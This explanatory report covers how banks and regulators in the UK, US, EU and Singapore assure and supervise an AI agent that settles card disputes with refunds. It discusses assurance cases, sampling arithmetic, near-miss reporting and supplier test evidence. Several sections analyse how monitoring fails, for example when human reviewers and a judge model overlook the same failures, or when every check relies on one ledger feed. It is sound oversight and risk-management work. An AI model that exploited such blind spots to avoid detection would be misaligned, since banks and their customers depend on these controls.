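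A few firms can test their systems with the regulator's help. In its feedback statement on AI Live Testing, the FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each, the first starting in October 2025, and promised an evaluation report after about twelve months. The scheme lets the regulator see how firms test AI in live use, and its lessons fed into the October examples. But ten to twenty firms that applied to take part are a poor guide to the rest of the sector, and a bank outside the scheme must still produce its own evidence.

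### What American regulators ask

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC replaced the 2011 guidance that American banks had relied on for checking models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new version, explains that the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It therefore covers neither the disputes agent nor the rule that checks its account numbers, though it could cover a conventional statistical fraud score. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

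Agents still face supervision despite that exclusion. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's blog post, cites a footnote under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance leaves out. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (October 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that American regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether banks can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down.

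The OCC then issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November, covering what the administration calls "Super Intelligence", with an emphasis on generative and agentic AI. Examiners may consider whether a bank's records are good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and whether the bank can suspend the agent and reverse any harm it causes, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its supplier changes it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

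The framework has four illustrative risk tiers, which depend more on consequences and autonomy than on technical sophistication. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) names payment agents among the uses that may get closer attention. The disputes agent would probably be one of these, since it posts refunds without approval. However, the framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the framework's language is mostly permissive, such as when it describes what a bank "may" document.

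Brokerage firms answer to a different body, FINRA, whose *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) includes a new discussion of agents. FINRA's concerns include agents that exceed their authority and chains of actions that are hard to reconstruct, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). For generative AI in general, FINRA describes practices including testing, logs of prompts and outputs, records of model versions, and human review (Goodwin, 2026).

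### The EU and Singapore

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed binding duties, but they apply only to high-risk systems and, after the postponement, not before December 2027. The provider of such a system must test it before release, design it so that people can oversee it, build in automatic logging, and monitor it after release. A firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and must normally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties would cover the disputes agent only if the bank also let it make decisions such as whether a customer qualifies for a loan.

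Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. Its recommendations include limiting what agents can access, keeping people accountable, and testing agents before and after deployment.

| Source | Status | Does it cover the disputes agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty and senior managers regime (UK) | Binding | Yes |
| FCA examples of October 2026 | Illustrations | Yes |
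| Regulation E (US) | Binding | Yes, for errors as the rule defines them |
| Bank guidance on model risk of April 2026 (US) | Guidance without enforceable standards | No |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | Aid for examiners | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises |
| FINRA oversight report | Guidance for brokerage firms | No |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
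| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Yes |

None of these appears to prescribe how many runs a firm must review or how often an agent may fail. The AI Act comes closest. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but lets them choose the thresholds. The OCC has no scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for each tier. Regulators can be more exact, as with the five-second limit for alerts in algorithmic trading.

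A single failure rate for all agents would make little sense, because a missing sentence and a missing £6,000 need different limits. But if no rate is prescribed, a bank could choose a lenient limit and meet it easily. A supervisor can guard against this by asking how the bank set each limit. For the refund warning, the bank could answer that it is prepared to compensate 40 unwarned customers a month, a figure the supervisor can challenge if it seems too high.

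### Reporting incidents and near misses

According to Legal 500, Rusu also announced that existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The bank therefore needs a working definition of a significant near miss.

Every refund that the account rule blocks is a near miss. The bank could log each one and report changes in the pattern to the FCA. A separate report on each would tell the FCA little, and reporting only actual losses would be worse, since the FCA would hear nothing until the rule failed. The rule usually blocks about four of the disputes agent's refunds a month. At that rate, chance alone would produce ten or more in fewer than one month in a hundred, so ten in a month would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

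Some near misses deserve a report even if they happen only once. Suppose the agent sends £6,000 to a stranger's account, the rule doesn't flag the payment, and the money comes back only because the stranger had closed the account. This is worth reporting because every control failed, even though the customer lost nothing.

For each event, the bank should record when the failure began, when someone who could act on it found out, how many customers it affected, which version of the agent was running and what stopped it. A bank that checks its ledger well will record more near misses than one that doesn't check, so a regulator that ranked banks by the number of reports would penalise the more careful bank. The EU's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, generally within 15 days, is narrower because it applies only to harm that has happened.

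### What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It states a claim, explains why the claim should be true, and presents the evidence. It also lists defeaters, the engineering term for anything that would show the claim to be false or unsupported. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written a version called a safety case.

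The format suits agents because it doesn't require anyone to explain how the model works internally. Banks' traditional validation emphasises such explanations. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants in three discussions with regulated firms in late 2025 thought that approach would not be sustainable as agents spread. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

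The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, partly because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. A bank can reduce this risk by giving someone outside the project the job of trying to disprove the case, with enough time and access to do it.

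### A case for the disputes agent

The bank's overall claim might be that one named version of the disputes agent can settle disputes with refunds below £1,000 without a person's approval, because it keeps each type of failure within the bank's limit. The claim specifies the version and the amount because the case lapses if either changes. A narrower claim for each type of failure supports the overall claim.

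| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.5% of runs lack a required warning | Software sends an approved text and holds the refund until the text is in the trace | A program's check of every trace; 800 reviews by people | A route to a refund that bypasses the rule |
| Fewer than 1 run in 500,000 sends money to the wrong account | The agent rarely enters a wrong account, and a rule blocks the refund when it does | The count of blocked refunds; 1,000 planted errors | The rule and the agent use the same outdated record |
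| No tool fault affects more than 30 disputes | Replays stop most faults before release, and ledger checks stop the rest | A timed drill with a deliberately broken tool | A ledger check that takes its figures from the tool |

Testing the agent alone could never show that it meets the limit on misdirected refunds, because that would take 1.5 million clean runs. Splitting the claim into the agent's error rate and the rule's miss rate makes it manageable:

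rate of misdirected refunds = rate at which the agent enters a wrong account × share of these that the rule misses

Suppose the rule blocks four refunds in a month of 40,000 runs. The agent's error rate is then probably below 1 in 4,400. The rule stopped all 1,000 planted errors, so it probably misses fewer than 0.3% of errors like them. Multiplying these two bounds gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1.5 million on the rate of errors that get past the rule, which is a third of the limit. Each of the first two bounds has 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%.

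The weak point is the phrase "errors like them", because real errors may differ from the planted ones. At the agent's usual rate of one error in 10,000 runs, the rule can miss at most one error in 50 and stay within the limit. If one real error in 50 came from an outdated record that the rule also relied on, those misses alone would reach the limit, and no planted account number would have revealed them. To show from live results that the rule misses fewer than one real error in 50, the bank would need the rule to stop about 149 real errors without missing any, which would take three years. But an engineer could find out in an afternoon whether the rule relies on the same records as the agent, by tracing where the rule gets its account number.

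The claim about tool faults is also limited, because a nightly ledger check is too slow for kinds of dispute that are much more common than cancelled subscriptions. For those disputes, the bank has to rely on the live rule that stops refunds after two wrong postings. The drill should therefore use the most common kind of dispute.

### What each practice contributes

The table collects the results for the disputes agent. The results assume careful reviewers and the arrangements already described, and the figures for the common omission apply to the agent before it was repaired.

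| Practice | Common omission | Rare severe error | Sudden fault | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 800 a month, read daily | About 40 a month | 8% chance of including one in a month | 80% chance of including one within three days | Failures that don't show in what reviewers open |
| Grading by people and a judge model together | Rate known to within about 1 point each month | 18% chance of reviewing one in a month | Same day, if the judge sees the ledger | Mistakes that both overlook |
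| Later records | Weeks, when the bank takes refunds back | Days or weeks, through complaints | First night, through reconciliation | Customers who never notice or complain |
| Simulation before launch | Almost certain to appear in 100 runs | 30,000 clean runs show a rate below 1 in 10,000, for covered cases only | Missed if the refund tool is a mock | Situations the scenarios leave out |
| Retesting and staged release | Before release or in the first week | 19% chance of appearing in the first two weeks | Before release, by replaying one call of that kind | Changes nobody announced |
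| Live rules | Before the refund | Before the money moves | After two wrong postings | Wrong data behind the rule |

Every practice can find the common omission, so the bank can choose among them largely on cost. For misdirected refunds, only the live rule is both fast and likely to work. A case that depends on a single control is fragile, so the bank should add a check built in a different way, such as a nightly comparison of each refund's destination with the card network's record of the original payment. This check would reveal a misdirected refund after it was sent, but while the bank still had a good chance of recovering the money.

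The sudden fault seems well covered because several practices would find it within days. But the sample, the judge model, the reconciliation and the live rule all depend on the same ledger data. If the ledger feed sent yesterday's balances by mistake, all four could fail together.

### When evidence adds up

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose 2,000 runs a month lack a warning, and each of two reviewers catches three in four of them. Both reviewers will miss about 125 of these runs if their mistakes are unrelated, but 500 if they always overlook the same ones, which is as many as one reviewer would miss alone.

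The bank can measure how much the two reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same 60 planted failures. If each misses 15 and their mistakes are unrelated, both should miss about four of the same failures. If they miss twelve of the same failures, the second reviewer catches only three of the 15 that the first missed.

Using the same judge model in simulation and live review is an especially easy mistake to make, and it can hide the same failures in both. Suppose that in 3% of runs the agent doesn't warn the customer that the bank may take back a refund. In another 2%, it calls the refund "provisional" without explaining this, and the judge wrongly accepts the answer. The measured failure rate is then 3% in both simulation and live use, which the bank takes as proof that the simulation is realistic. Engineers fix the missing warnings, both figures fall to zero, and the bank concludes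 that it has met its limit. The true rate is still 2%, which is four times the limit and affects 800 customers a month.

More simulated runs would only make the bank more confident in the wrong answer. If people read 400 random live runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, they should find about eight of the vague warnings. Switching to a different judge model might help, but it might not. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry group that advises the central bank noted that failures can be correlated within and between firms even where the underlying models differ. They were discussing advanced uses of AI in general, but two judge models with similar training could easily share a misunderstanding about refunds.

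The bank also cannot add failure-free runs from before a model update to those from after it. If it has 400 of each, only the 400 later runs count, so the upper bound on the current agent's failure rate is 0.75% instead of 0.375%.

### What the research covers

A bank looking for a model of the whole argument will mostly find parts of it in published research. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) screened 4,767 records and classified 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. The largest group, 105 papers, evaluated agents' behaviour. Only 14 focused on temporal validity, or whether an agent still behaves acceptably as its memory, software and surroundings change. Work on regulation relied mainly on assurance cases and analysis of the rules, while work on multi-agent systems relied mainly on benchmarks.

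Mirto and colleagues conclude that regulators have stated what firms must demonstrate, at least for medical devices, but the engineering research that should provide the methods is split across five fields. A hospital or bank therefore has to combine a benchmark from one field with a monitoring method from another and an argument from a third. They propose to close this gap with explicit limits on autonomy, tests that search for harmful sequences of actions, monitoring during use, and evidence in a form that auditors can check. These proposals are their own interpretation and don't follow from the counts.

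The counts also have limits. One person screened the records, and the review measures how much researchers have published on each subject, not how good the work is. Half of the single-database records came from IEEE Xplore, an engineering library. The review excludes anything first published after March 2026, so it misses much of the recent work on agents in customer service. Its worked examples use invented defects and come from medicine, industry and transport. Still, a shortage of work on temporal validity is a problem for anyone writing an assurance case, because suppliers can change an agent faster than a bank can collect evidence about it.

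### Who tests, who pays and who sees the failures

OCC examiners may expect a bank to use independent review, among other methods, to establish that its controls still work, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The FCA similarly wants compliance, risk and internal audit teams to have the expertise to challenge a use of AI and the authority to intervene.

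The engineers who built the disputes agent know best where it is likely to break, so they should help test it and can write the ordinary scenarios. Someone else should write the held-back scenarios, plant the failures in the review queue and decide whether the results meet the limits. Internal audit can then regrade a small random sample of cases using the original traces and ledger entries, without seeing the first verdicts.

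An outside tester isn't necessarily independent. A supplier that pays for a test of its own agent wants a pass, and so does a bank with a launch date. The tester may hope for more work from either. It helps to agree the fee, the pass mark and the number of runs before testing starts, and to have the tester send the full results directly to both the bank's risk team and the people who ordered the test.

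Access to the failures matters more than who ran the tests. Suppose an agent omits a required warning in 5% of runs, and its supplier tests it in batches of 60. Each batch has about a 5% chance of being clean, meaning that it contains no omissions. If the supplier runs 20 batches, there is a 61% chance that at least one is clean, and a buyer who sees only that batch will think the agent is excellent. The buyer should therefore ask for a record of every batch, including those the supplier stopped early or set aside.

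### Evidence from suppliers

The bank remains responsible for an agent it rents. The FCA criticised firms that accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority also considers firms responsible under consumer law for the agents they rent, according to Legal 500.

A useful test report from a supplier would include the exact version tested, the number of runs, how the supplier chose the scenarios, who graded the results, how often the graders were wrong, and a description of every failure. The bank can then check the report against a smaller test of its own. Suppose the supplier reports omissions in 0.5% of runs and the bank finds five in 200 runs. If the supplier's rate applied to the bank's disputes, the chance of finding five or more would be less than 1%. The supplier may have reported its results honestly but tested easier cases.

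The bank's contracts with its suppliers determine whether it can get this evidence. The FCA recommends that firms consider stronger rights to notice of model updates. Members of the Bank of England's consortium observed that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms have limited control over them. A bank should also ask for access to the traces, permission to run its own tests, and enough time on the old version to finish a retest.

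Even good contracts leave the bank dependent on the supplier. One firm the FCA looked at had to redesign its product after the underlying model was retired. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three largest providers of model access accounted for 54% of reported model-access relationships, and only a minority of cloud relationships had tested exit plans, according to Lewis Silkin. If many banks accept the same supplier's test report, one mistake in it could affect them all.

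American rules on banks' suppliers may soon loosen. In September 2026 the banking agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance, which they believe banks had applied too rigidly. Under the proposal, banks would match their checks to the risk of each relationship and could accept some remaining risk, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). Risk-based checks should still be thorough for a supplier whose agent moves customers' money.

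### The cost for a small firm

The FCA lets smaller firms use simpler controls, and the American guidance on model risk is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But a small firm has to review about as many cases as a large one to check the same error limit. Checking the limit on omissions takes about 600 clean reviews, which is 1.5% of a month's work at the bank with 40,000 disputes and 60% at one with 1,000. At fifteen minutes each, the reviews would take the smaller bank 150 hours. A clerk could approve all 1,000 refunds in 67 hours, at four minutes each. The smaller bank may therefore be better off keeping a person in charge of refunds, even though a clerk will miss some errors.

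A small bank could try to justify a looser limit, because one misdirected refund a year does similar harm to either bank. That is about 1 in 500,000 disputes at the large bank but 1 in 12,000 at the small one, so each dispute at the small bank would carry about 40 times the risk. The small bank's customers might reasonably object to that.

A small bank can keep up with a large one on fixed controls. The account rule costs about the same to run on 1,000 disputes as on 40,000, and testing it is cheap because a program can generate the planted errors. Suppose the small bank plants 10,000 wrong account numbers instead of 1,000 and the rule stops them all. If the rule then has nothing to block in a month of 1,000 live disputes, the combined bound is about 1 in 1.1 million, which meets the large bank's limit. The bound again covers only errors like the planted ones.

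Small banks that rent the same agent could share the cost of writing scenarios and planted failures. Each bank would still have to run them against its own ledger, policies and version of the refund tool, because a fault in any of these could affect only that bank.
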